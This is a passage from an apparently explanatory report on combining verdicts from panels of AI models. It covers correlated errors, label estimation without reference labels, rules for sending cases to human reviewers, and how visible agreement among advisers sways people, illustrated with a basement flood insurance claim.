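The agreement between the 60% and 70% models is weaker evidence if their errors are correlated. If their errors are independent, their agreement favours "yes" by 3.5 to 1, and the dissenter has a 72% chance of being right. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, those figures become 2.4 to 1 and 79%. At the highest correlation these accuracies allow, about 0.8, the 70% model is right whenever the 60% model is. Their agreement then favours "yes" by 2 to 1, slightly less than the 70% model's vote alone, and the dissenter is right 82% of the time. These figures assume that the dissenter's errors are independent of the others'.

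In more extreme cases, ignoring correlation can reverse the answer. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three models, two of which tend to vote together. For one pattern of votes, a calculation that assumes independence gives "yes" a probability of 96.8%, when the true probability is 3.8%. The example is contrived, since the two correlated models are wrong more than 80% of the time and this pattern appears in only about one case in 400. But the paper also proves that the problem can persist with any number of models, even if each is right more often than not.

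The paper's tests on real data are more relevant to a working team. With six judge models, a method that estimated how the votes depend on one another was 90% accurate at judging whether a passage answered a question, compared with 82% for weighted voting and 80% for a simple majority. It beat weighted voting by seven points on toxic comments and faulty summaries. This is a better result than Kohli got from correlation-based weights. The method needed no labels, but the tests used 1,000 to 3,000 past cases, so it would suit a team with a large archive rather than a reviewer with three outputs and one claim.

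### Estimating accuracy without reference labels

The log-odds rule needs each model's accuracy, which normally requires labelled cases. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, devised a way to estimate error rates without them. They had patient records in mind, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may be unavailable. Applied to a panel's past cases, the method works as follows:

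1. Guess the answer to each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate how often each model gives each answer when "yes" is true and when "no" is true.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer in every case, so that more accurate models count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when a team suspects that each model has its own systematic bias. It also describes an extension called GLAD, which estimates each case's difficulty as well as each model's ability.

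A serious weakness of Dawid–Skene is that it assumes independent errors, so it can overrate sources that make the same mistakes. If A and B make the same mistake on most water claims, the method will rate them as reliable and C as unreliable. In Kohli's panel of nine, Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain majority vote on one set of sentence pairs (70.7% against 72.0%), but slightly better at choosing the likelier explanation (89.5% against 88.7%).

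The other weakness is that the method assumes every case has one true answer. Kohli's *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to two sets of content that many people had rated as safe or unsafe. In the set with more complete ratings, the method gave a single answer more than 99% probability on 98% of items. It did so by treating dissenters as incompetent, estimating that raters recognised truly safe content only 50% to 61% of the time. Kohli acknowledges that the test uses the raters' actual split as its standard, so it can't show that the split was right. Still, the method is unsuitable for deciding what "flood" means, because it turns reasonable disagreement into error rates.

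Even a small amount of labelled data substantially improves accuracy estimates on factual questions, according to *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), which cites earlier research. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to set the starting estimates for two model classifiers. With only two models, some outside information is essential because their votes alone can't show which is right when they differ.

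### Finding the crux

Most disagreements contain several differences, and only some of them matter. To find the crux, the reviewer can write out each output as a short chain of steps and look for the first step where they differ. In the flood case, A's chain might be that water covered a dry floor, that this is a flood and that the exclusion therefore applies. C's might be that a flood is the overflow of a body of water, that a water main isn't one and that the exclusion therefore doesn't apply. They differ on the meaning of "flood". The outputs might also give different depths for the water, but the reviewer can set that difference aside for now because neither chain uses the depth, though it could be the crux under the English test.

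The reviewer can check a suspected crux by changing it. For example, the handler tells A to assume that a flood must come from a body of water, then runs A again. If A still outputs "yes", its answer depends on something else, and the handler has to keep looking.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, give an example with a checkable answer. The puzzle is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once, and to pick the correct intermediate result from a list. GPT-4o chose 6 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7. When the two models debated, GPT-4o defended the simplicity of its approach for several rounds and objected to fractions. These arguments were irrelevant to the crux, which was whether GPT-4o had a solution that followed the rules. Its best attempt, 3 × 7 + 3, used only three of the numbers, while Claude's solution,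 (3 + 3/7) × 7, used all four. A reviewer who knows to check this can settle the dispute with one line of arithmetic.

### Letting models resolve their own disagreement

Jiang and colleagues built a procedure called Disagreement Resolution around this idea. In a standard debate, each model has to defend its first answer to the end. In Disagreement Resolution, the models may change position:

1. Two models answer the same question separately and give their reasoning.
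2. Each model reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists every specific conflict and states which side has the stronger argument on each.
3. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's, then restates its reasoning and its confidence.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the models agree, for up to five rounds.
5. A judge reads the final positions and chooses an answer, and may overrule the models even if they agree.

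The experiment used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions and two pairs of models. The judges were right 62.1% of the time with Disagreement Resolution, 57.0% when they read separate arguments from the two models, 49.2% with debate, and 19.6% with no help. Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of dataset, judge and model pair, and in 11 of 12 when the researchers balanced the questions so that each model in a pair started out right about half the time.

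None of the judges were human. They were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, both much weaker than the models they judged, and their weakness seems to matter. In a further test with one of the pairs, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with Disagreement Resolution than with debate, but stronger judges did about three points better with debate. A human expert who can follow the arguments might therefore gain nothing from the procedure. (Experiments on debate before human judges are a separate body of evidence.)

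The choice of questions also helped, because Jiang and colleagues kept only those on which exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. A real reviewer can't select cases this way and will see some where both models are wrong. Even on the selected questions, taking the first answer of the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the full procedure, although a team would need to know which model was stronger. Results also varied by pair. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking did better together than Kimi alone (67.6% against 64.9%), while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse together than Claude alone (56.5% against 64.4%).

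The most serious limit is that the models often converged on the wrong answer. They reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini as judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Most of the errors therefore arose when the model that had been right switched to the wrong answer. The calibration scores imply that models were about as confident when wrong as when right, so their stated confidence gave little warning. A reviewer who saw only the final agreement would not know that one model had first given the correct answer. Anyone using such a procedure should show the reviewer the models' first answers and the argument that led a model to switch.

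### When to reject every output or leave the case undecided

When models disagree on a question with three or more possible answers, all of them can be wrong. If a yes-or-no question has a right answer, one side of a split must be right, but the reviewer may still need to reject every output. The question may be badly framed. For example, if some of the water in the basement came from the main and some was groundwater that had been seeping in for weeks, a single "yes" or "no" for the whole loss could be wrong. The outputs may also share a premise that the reviewer has found to be false, such as an exclusion from an expired version of the policy. If an output has the right answer but a bad argument, the reviewer can adopt the answer but should write new reasons for it.

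It makes sense to leave a case undecided when the reviewer can name evidence they could get that would settle it, and when waiting would cost less than the expected loss from deciding now. Suppose the handler's three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 90%, and they disagree as before, this time about whether the water came from the main. Following the dissenter has a 28% chance of being wrong. If a mistake would cost $75,000, the expected loss is $21,000, so a $500 inspection that would settle the matter is clearly worth waiting for.

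This calculation doesn't work for disputes about meaning, which have no accuracy figure. The reviewer may need to refer such a dispute to whoever has authority over the criterion. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* points out that institutions usually settle ambiguity through recognisable procedures, with traceable reasoning and named authors, so that others can contest the result. A model usually gives a finished answer without those safeguards. A reviewer who leaves a case open should therefore record the competing readings, what would decide between them and who will decide.

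Some fields have a rule for cases that remain open. In *Sosa*, the New Jersey judges followed the rule that ambiguity in an exclusion favours the policyholder. A claims handler applying that rule doesn't have to decide which of two reasonable readings is better, because finding that both are reasonable is enough to reject the exclusion. A split panel doesn't establish that both are reasonable, since one of the models may have misread the policy, so the handler has to check that each reading fits the policy's wording and definitions.

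## Which cases should reach the reviewer

Few teams have the staff or time for a person to decide every case. Roche reports that Elsevier's comparison of four AI models in early 2024 took 45 subject experts four weeks. Most teams therefore use a routing rule to send some cases to the reviewer, and accept the panel's answer on the rest.

| Rule | What the reviewer sees | What the team accepts unseen | Where it fails |
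|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | Every case | Nothing | High cost, and attention may slip when errors are rare |
| Review disagreements | Cases on which the outputs differ | Unanimous answers | Errors that the whole panel shares |
| Review low confidence | Cases below a confidence cutoff | Confident answers | Confident errors |
| Review by stakes | Cases in which a mistake would be costly | Low-stakes answers | Small errors that add up, and stakes that the team misjudges |

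### What a disagreement rule hides

Suppose the insurer runs its three models on 1,000 claims, and the claims handler reviews only those where the outputs differ. Each model is still 80% accurate. The table compares the case where the models' errors are independent with the earlier example, where the models give one shared answer in 40% of cases.

| | Independent errors | Shared answers |
|---|---|---|
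| Cases sent to the handler | 480 | 288 |
| Unanimous cases accepted unseen | 520 | 712 |
| Wrong answers among the unanimous cases | 8 | 85 |
| Wrong majority answers among the split cases | 96 | 58 |
| Accuracy if the handler decides every split case correctly | 99.2% | 91.5% |

Shared errors reduce the handler's workload by 40%, but about ten times as many mistakes never reach the handler. A manager who judged the system by how much work it saved would therefore prefer the worse panel. With independent errors, the handler gets a chance to correct 96 of the majority's 104 mistakes, which leaves 8 uncorrected. With shared errors, the handler gets a chance to correct only 58 of 142, which leaves 84.

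Sending the reviewer only the cases where models disagree also changes the mix of questions the reviewer sees. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that models disagree more on texts that divide people, so the queue will contain many ambiguous cases. A factual error that every model makes will never reach the reviewer.

### Disagreement rules in practice

In the code-labelling study by Yuan and colleagues, more cases went to human reviewers when tasks were harder, but the unreviewed answers were also less accurate.

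| Task | Share that people reviewed | Error rate among the rest | Hidden errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript or not | 0% | 0.9% | 9 |
| Web development or not | 6.7% | 4.8% | 45 |
| Five fixed categories | 33.3% | 8.5% | 57 |
| New categories | 67.2% | 16.4% | 54 |

The last error rate is uncertain by about 12 percentage points. The developers who wrote the reference labels could use AI tools, which may have made the models look more accurate than they were.

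*How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and two others extracted 22 details from each of 91 articles about AI in brain imaging. All four gave the same answer on 910 of 1,994 items. Of those answers, 14.2% failed to match the experts' answer exactly, though only 4.7% differed in meaning. The exact-match rate for unanimous answers was 96.6% on simple details, 73.2% on moderately complex ones and 38.1% on the most complex, though the last figure is based on only 21 items.

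A rule that considers both agreement and question type can be much safer than one that considers agreement alone. Accepting every unanimous answer automated 45.6% of the items, with a mismatch rate of 14.2%. Accepting unanimous answers only on simple details automated 26.3%, with a mismatch rate of 3.4%. Disagreements were also worth reviewing, because when all four outputs differed, at least one had the right meaning 96% of the time.

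In *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026) added a test that the panel of models had to pass before helping decide which of 2,514 abstracts might be relevant to a research review. Three people screened 471 abstracts and settled their differences. If the models' unanimous answers had matched those decisions too poorly, the team would have gone back to manual screening. The models were unanimous on 402 of the 471 and differed from the human decision on only five of those, so the team went ahead. People then had to resolve 396 of the remaining abstracts. The study reports a saving of over 70% in manual decisions, but it counts only two screeners for the first 471 abstracts. Counting all three reduces the saving to about 62%.

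One person later screened the other unanimous cases too. Across all 2,049, the models differed from the human decision on 46 (2.2%). Of these, 44 were among the 279 "include" answers (16%) and two were among the 1,770 "exclude" answers (0.1%). This imbalance suits the task, because a wrong inclusion adds some reading, while a wrong exclusion can lose a relevant study. In an insurance panel, the same imbalance could mean that most of the errors the reviewer never saw were wrongly rejected claims.

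In Grayzel (2026), *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, three inexpensive models graded 1,000 proofs of olympiad-style problems, and a proof passed only if all three passed it. Compared with a human grader's verdicts, this rule produced 45 wrong passes and 76 wrong fails, and about one pass in seven was wrong. A majority vote would have produced roughly 107 wrong passes and 30 wrong fails, so unanimity is the better rule when wrong passes are worse than wrong fails. Because unanimity fails every proof on which the models split, sending those proofs to a person might have corrected some of the 76 wrong fails.

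Human graders had given 32 of the 45 wrongly passed proofs a score of 4 or 5 out of 7, just below the pass mark of 6. The models could choose only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round such proofs up or down. The answer options a team gives its models can therefore lead them to make the same errors.

Unanimous answers deserve review when they contradict an existing record. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) looked for mistakes in a test's answer key using three models that interpret images. On 134 questions (8.9%), all usable model answers matched one another but not the key. The audit sends these questions to a person instead of correcting the key automatically, because the models often chose the same wrong option.

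### Routing by confidence

A rule based on the models' confidence can catch cases where they agree but are unsure. Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, tested one on ratings of the clarifying questions that a search engine offers when a query is ambiguous. Four models each gave a rating from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. The system accepted the panel's rating only if the models' average confidence was high and their confidence levels were similar. The researchers chose the cutoffs using human labels for a tenth of the data. Across five rating tasks, the rule reduced human effort by 24% to 45%.

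The final labels matched human ratings far better than any single model did, but the test almost guaranteed this. For flagged cases, the system inserted existing human ratings instead of having someone review the cases afresh. Those ratings also served as the reference labels, so every "reviewed" case counted as correct, and the remaining errors must all be among the labels the system accepted without review. In the task of rating which question users would prefer, 239 of 1,034 final labels were wrong, and the system had accepted only about 465 without review. Roughly half of the accepted labels were therefore wrong, although most of these errors were a single point. The same calculation gives error rates of 53% to 71% for accepted labels in the other four tasks.

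Stated confidence may be part of the problem. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) measured how well GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence separated verdicts that people agreed with from those they didn't. Stated confidence scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another measure scored 0.72 to 0.76. It prompts the model five times, each time with sample judgements from a different simulated annotator, and averages the probabilities that the model assigns to each answer.

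The paper then uses confidence to give a statistical guarantee:

1. People label a calibration set, which had 500 cases in the main tests. The model gives a verdict and a confidence score on the same cases.
2. The team chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%.
3. Starting with a very strict confidence cutoff, the method calculates the highest plausible rate of disagreement among the cases above it.
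4. The method lowers the cutoff in steps and stops before that rate exceeds the limit, here 10%.
5. On new cases, verdicts above the cutoff stand. The rest go to a stronger model with its own cutoff, and stay undecided if no model is confident enough. A reviewer could take these.

Jung and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 random divisions of a dataset of summaries. With a 90% target, the method decided 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of trials. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence reached 90% decided 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42.0% of trials. People agreed less with one another on the cases the method left undecided, which suggests that it was leaving the right cases undecided.

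The guarantee covers only agreement with people, so it can't protect against a mistake that most annotators would make too. It also applies to the accepted cases as a group, so at a 90% target, as many as 100 of every 1,000 accepted verdicts could conflict with the human view, with no indication of which ones. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the approach relies on disagreement falling as confidence rises, and shows that GPT-4's confidence did not always follow this pattern. A team should check for the pattern in its own labelled cases before choosing a cutoff.

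### Routing by stakes

Under a stakes rule, the reviewer sees cases in which a mistake would have serious consequences, even if every model is confident and they all agree. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) describes an audit that works partly this way. Cases on which two models disagree go into a review queue. Specialists check the most consequential cases against official sources, and agreement between the models isn't enough to close a case. The audit has no human reference labels, so it supports the design but can't show how many errors the design would prevent.

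If a review costs $50 and always finds any error, it is worthwhile when the chance of error multiplied by the cost of a mistake exceeds $50. With the shared answers, 11.9% of unanimous answers are wrong, so the handler should review any unanimous case in which a mistake would cost more than about $420. With independent errors, only 1.5% are wrong and the threshold rises to $3,250, so review is still worthwhile for a $75,000 basement.

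The size of a claim can be a poor guide to how much its interpretation matters. A $300 claim may be the first for a burst main under a new policy wording, and the handler's reading of that wording could then govern hundreds of later claims. It makes sense to send the reviewer the first few cases under any new criterion, whatever their value.

### Random checks of unanimous cases

A team that accepts unanimous answers without review needs to check a random sample of them, because disagreements reveal little about errors that all the models share. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Zero errors in 100 cases therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3%. Getting below 1% takes about 300 cases with no errors, and nearly the same number whether the pool is 5,000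 or 5 million. The upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n* if the check finds one error and about 6.3/*n* if it finds two.

In *SynthAVE*, an expert checked 400 product labels on which the labelling system and the panel's majority agreed. The expert overturned none of the 100 unanimous labels and 12 of the 300 on which the panel had split. Finding no errors in 100 unanimous labels is still consistent with an error rate of up to 3% among such labels.

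The right sample size depends on the purpose. With the shared answers, a random sample of 25 of the 712 unanimous cases would include at least one error about 96% of the time, which is enough for an early warning. With independent errors, a sample of 25 would include an error only about a third of the time. Estimating an error rate near 12% to within five percentage points takes about 160 checks, or about 130 if the pool has only 712 cases.

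The team should also sample unanimous cases separately for each answer. In Hilkenmeier and colleagues' data, nearly all the errors in unanimous cases were in "include" answers, but a random sample of 100 unanimous cases would contain only about 14 "include" answers.

Cases sampled for audit should look like any others to the reviewer. Reviewers may look less closely if they know that the models agreed, or more closely than usual if they know that a case is an audit. The *SynthAVE* expert could see the majority's label while checking it, which may have lowered the number of overturned labels. A better arrangement puts the sampled cases in the same queue as the disagreements, doesn't show why each case is there, and hides the models' outputs until the reviewer has recorded a first judgment.

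### Workload and rare errors

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Searching an image differs from judging an argument, so the size of the effect may not carry over to reviewing AI outputs.

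If a reviewer missed 30% of errors, finding none in 300 cases would show only that the error rate was below about 1.4%, not 1%. Mixing unanimous cases with disagreements should help the reviewer miss fewer errors, because it makes errors less rare. In the three-model example with independent errors, 1.5% of unanimous answers are wrong, compared with 20% of majority answers on split cases. The team can also add a few cases with known errors to measure how many the reviewer misses, as long as it excludes those cases when estimating the error rate.

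Sending people too many cases can also make them less responsive. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a computer reminder for each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Repeated reminders also lowered acceptance, but workload itself had no clear effect. The study didn't measure whether the clinicians were right, but it suggests that a team should avoid sending the same dispute repeatedly. If 40 claims depend on what "flood" means, the reviewer can decide the meaning once and then check only whether each claim fits it.

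Estimates of saved work can also encourage reviewers to hurry. Sanlier and colleagues calculated that reviewers would spend 59% less effort if they accepted unanimous answers and quickly checked those on which three of four models agreed. They assumed that a quick check takes a fifth of the effort of a full review, but did not time any reviewers. When only three models agreed, their answer was wrong in meaning 27% of the time, so hurried checks could miss many errors.

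## How reviewers react to visible agreement and dissent

Reviewers often see how the models voted, such as two for "yes" and one for "no". Psychologists studied how people react to agreeing and conflicting advisers long before AI panels existed. They found that people grow more confident when advisers agree, and often pay little attention to why.

### What research on human advice found

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, had 240 people read fake news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four positive articles that each cited a different expert, plus one negative article. A second group read the same five articles, but with all four positive ones citing the same expert. A third group read one positive article and one negative. On a 100-point scale, belief that the economy would improve was 15 points higher in the group that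 read four experts than in the third group, and 13 points higher in the group that read one expert cited four times. The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance.

The result held among participants who later identified every cited expert correctly, so they had not simply overlooked the repetition. In another experiment, half the participants said beforehand that articles with separate sources were more believable than articles sharing one, yet their ratings did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Only about 40 of these participants were in each condition, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

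The result was similar when students with no expertise had supposedly written the articles, so it probably can't be explained by people assuming that several journalists chose the same expert because that expert was especially good. The exception was an event that anyone could witness, a bear on a school campus. Four witnesses raised belief by 23 points, while one witness cited four times raised it by only 4. A claims handler might therefore discount three outputs that all rely on one witness to the burst main, yet be swayed by three that take their reading of "flood" from the same legal commentary, though this is an extrapolation because the experiments involved neither AI nor legal questions.

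Agreement can also make people more confident in less accurate answers. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, asked people to estimate the calories in foods, then showed them three other people's estimates before they revised their own. In half the trials the three estimates were drawn at random from a pool of 100, and in the other half they were the ones closest to the participant's first estimate, which a note on the screen explained. Participants' answers were more accurate after they saw the random estimates. But extracts from the paper in a blog post, *Echo Chamber Confidence*, show that their confidence rose only after they saw the closest estimates. They also bet on their accuracy more often in those trials (58% against 42%).

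Disagreement tends to lower confidence. *Confidence in aggregation of expert opinions* (Budescu and Rantilla, 2000) proposes a mathematical model in which a decision-maker becomes less confident as the experts' forecasts appear further apart.

People also tend to pick one opinion when averaging would do better. Suppose two models estimate the cost of repairing the basement at $60,000 and $84,000, and the true cost is $75,000. The estimates are wrong by $15,000 and $9,000, but their average is wrong by only $3,000 because the errors partly cancel. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) concludes from earlier research that people are reluctant to average and prefer to rely on an expert. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants did average other people's estimates, but they often ignored advice when revising their own. Reviewers can't average two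 readings of a word such as "flood".

### Panels of one, three and five advisers

*More Isn't Always Better* tested how people react to several AI advisers. Its 348 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, each made 50 yes-or-no predictions in one of three tasks: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. They gave a first answer, read the advice one adviser at a time and then gave a final answer.

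The advisers were decision trees, not language models. A decision tree is a simple program that reaches a prediction through a series of branching questions. Each adviser was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of each prediction, based on the three features that had influenced it most.

The main study compared panels of one, three and five advisers among 260 of the participants. On the income task, people with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with one. On the dating task, median accuracy rose from about 64% to 68%. Panel size made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

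The vote itself had a much larger effect. In the table, RAIR is how often people whose first answer was wrong switched to a correct majority answer, and RSR is how often people whose first answer was right kept it when the majority was wrong.

| Task and measure | 3–0 | 2–1 | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, RAIR | 90% | 46% | 99% | 80% | 31% |
| Income, RSR | 21% | 60% | 20% | 51% | 68% |
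| Reoffending, RAIR | 54% | 31% | 68% | 35% | 22% |
| Reoffending, RSR | 42% | 75% | 58% | 50% | 84% |
| Dating, RAIR | 59% | 37% | 63% | 43% | 24% |
| Dating, RSR | 32% | 65% | 44% | 62% | 67% |

When three advisers unanimously gave the wrong answer about someone's income, people who had started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one adviser dissented. But a dissenter also made people about half as likely to switch to a correct majority. In panels of five, a lone dissenter significantly reduced switching on the reoffending and dating tasks. The evidence that it helped people keep correct answers is weaker, since none of the differences between 5–0 and 4–1 votes was significant, and in one case people kept correct answers less often when there was a dissenter.

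Advice improved accuracy on all three tasks when the vote was 2–1 or 4–1, but on none when it was 3–2. The paper attributes the 3–2 result to confusion and overload. If the advisers' errors were independent, opposing votes would cancel, and a 3–2 vote would be as informative as a 2–1 vote. People gained from 2–1 votes but not from 3–2 votes, which suggests that five conflicting explanations were harder to use than three. But the advisers' errors were probably correlated, so the 3–2 majorities may also have been less accurate.

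Abandoning a correct answer because a panel is unanimous can be reasonable. Participants' first answers were right about 64% of the time. If their errors and the advisers' were all independent, three unanimous advisers who contradicted a participant would be right 88% of the time, while a 2–1 majority against them would be right only 57% of the time. It is therefore sensible to follow a unanimous panel and hesitate over a split one, so the experiment can't fully separate using agreement as evidence from giving in to a group.

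The study's evidence of social pressure is weak. Participants rated the pressure they felt between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Of 18 correlations between switching and either felt pressure or the AI's perceived intelligence, three were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. In a second study with 88 new participants, giving the three advisers on each panel human faces, names and a conversational tone changed neither accuracy nor reliance.

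### Agreement that carries no information

Testing whether visible agreement persuades people even when it shouldn't requires cases in which agreement is unrelated to accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* used such cases in a study of 240 people, who judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. GPT-5.1 gave three verdicts on each car, one based on its photographs, one on its specifications and one on both. All participants saw the verdict based on both, and half also saw the other two.

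The researchers chose 64 cars so that agreement between the photograph and specification assessments did not indicate whether the overall verdict was right. The verdict was right for exactly 75% of the cars whether the assessments agreed or differed. The researchers also balanced both groups between reasonable and overpriced cars. They randomly assigned half the participants to see the separate assessments, so any difference between the two halves on the same kind of car comes from seeing them.

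| | Separate assessments hidden | Separate assessments shown |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agree: accepted correct verdicts | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Assessments agree: overrode wrong verdicts | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Assessments differ: accepted correct verdicts | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Assessments differ: overrode wrong verdicts | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Visible agreement made people accept the verdict more often, whether it was right or wrong, while visible disagreement had almost no effect. Accuracy on the agreed cases still rose by 3.8 points because the AI was right on three-quarters of them. If visible agreement changed acceptance rates by the same amounts with a less accurate AI, it would reduce accuracy if the AI was right on fewer than about 58% of agreed cases.

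Participants couldn't have known that agreement was worthless here, and they got no feedback to learn it from. So the experiment shows that agreement persuades people, but not that they were foolish to trust it. The override figures are based on only eight wrong verdicts in each group of cars. The assessments all came from one model, so the closest parallel is a panel of several runs of the same model.

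### Second opinions

In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people decided whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of 20 reviews. Some also saw a second opinion from another person. In the first experiment, which had 428 participants, the second opinions agreed with the AI on about 77%, 51% or 30% of reviews.

All three kinds of second opinion reduced overreliance and increased under-reliance, and the effects were strongest when the second opinion disagreed most often. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. On individual reviews, a second opinion that disagreed with the AI cut the odds that a participant followed the AI by roughly 60% to 75%, whether the AI was right or wrong. A second opinion that agreed did not make participants more likely to follow the AI.

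In a second experiment with 516 participants, the same human opinions were labelled as coming from either another person or another AI. The label made no significant difference. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that saw second opinions, so a second opinion can reduce accuracy even when it makes people more sceptical of wrong advice.

In a third experiment with 336 people, some could request second opinions and the rest received none. Just over a third of those with the option ever used it. Among the 31 who requested opinions that usually agreed with the AI, overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% among similar people without the option, and underreliance did not rise significantly. This is the paper's most encouraging result, but it comes from a small, self-selected group. Among everyone who had the option, underreliance rose and overreliance did not fall significantly.

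Participants took a median of 176 seconds to complete the first experiment, though each of the 20 reviews was at least 280 words long. Most can't have read the reviews in full, so the results may apply more to people who skim a case and look for a shortcut than to claims handlers who study the policy.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Comparison | Effect of agreement | Effect of disagreement |
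|---|---|---|---|
| *More Isn't Always Better* | Unanimous panels against split ones | More switching to the majority | Less switching to the majority |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Separate assessments shown or hidden | More acceptance | No clear change |
| Lu and colleagues | Second opinion shown or absent | No increase in acceptance | Less acceptance |

The panel experiment is compatible with both of the others. It compares unanimous votes with split ones, so the difference could arise because agreement attracts people, because disagreement puts them off, or both. The other two experiments seem to conflict, and their designs may help explain why.

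One difference between the studies is how much room there was for acceptance to rise. Lu and colleagues estimated that a typical participant without a second opinion already followed the AI about 87% of the time when it was right and 79% when it was wrong. An agreeing opinion could add little to those rates. People judging cars accepted only about 70% of correct verdicts when they saw the overall verdict alone.

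Another possible explanation is that the car display seemed to settle the dispute. When the two car assessments differed, the overall verdict had to match one of them, and participants may have assumed that the system had already weighed the conflict. A film review with one opinion on each side left the disagreement unresolved. Neither study tested these explanations, and the studies also differed in their tasks and participants.

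Across the experiments, visible agreement and dissent mostly changed how readily people accepted the AI's answer, and did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Whether that raises accuracy depends on how often the accepted answers are right, which a team can estimate from its past cases.

### How to show a panel to a reviewer

Showing reviewers three outputs is a reasonable starting point. *More Isn't Always Better* is the only one of these experiments to vary the number of AI advisers, and it found gains from three but none from five. With only 26 to 32 people in each group, it could have missed a small benefit from five. A long row of matching outputs could also impress reviewers more than it should. In *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?*, participants rated larger groups as more accurate than smaller ones, especially when group size was obvious. Kohli's nine models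 carried only about two effective votes, so "nine out of nine" would look like much stronger evidence than it was.

A team can still run more models than it shows. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* found that a few selected judges matched or outperformed the whole crowd under a wide range of conditions, and that people found this approach appealing. Those judges were human, and none of the AI experiments tested showing only selected models. The selection should not depend on which models agree, since that would create the same false consensus as in the calorie estimates.

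Showing minority views has been tested more, with mixed results. A dissenting second opinion made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but also less likely to accept right ones, and the dissenting car assessment had neither effect. *More Isn't Always Better* recommends highlighting minority views to prompt reflection, but it tested only the effect of having a dissenter, not of highlighting one. Lu and colleagues suggest, also without testing it, giving the reasons behind a second opinion so that people can work out which side is right. For the flood claim, reviewers would see C's argument that a water main isn't a body of water beside the argument it disputes, instead of only a two-to-one vote.

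*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* proposes showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, to stop agreement from persuading people. This is also untested, and it has the weakness that a reviewer who learns the rule will realise the assessments agreed whenever they are not shown.

Warning reviewers that outputs aren't independent may do little on its own. People in the calorie experiment became more confident even though they were told that the estimates had been chosen to match their own. Yousif and colleagues reminded people to attend to the articles' sources and made them recall the sources before giving a rating, but in the main analysis ratings did not differ significantly between one expert and four. A further analysis that removed extreme ratings found that people partly discounted the single expert. Nobody has yet tested such warnings with a panel of language models.

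A more promising option is to have the reviewer count sources instead of answers. If A and B both rely on the same news report, the display could combine them into one entry that names the report as its source. The display could also show a track record, for example that unanimous answers to similar factual questions were right 88% of the time. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites earlier studies in which information about an AI's likely correctness helped people decide when to rely on it, but leaves the use of such information when assessments conflict to future research.

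For a question of interpretation, there may be no track record to show. The display could instead list each distinct reading of "flood" once, with the best argument for it, however many models gave that reading. The claims handler would then see two readings and no two-to-one majority to follow. None of the three experiments tested this format, and all used questions with a reference label.

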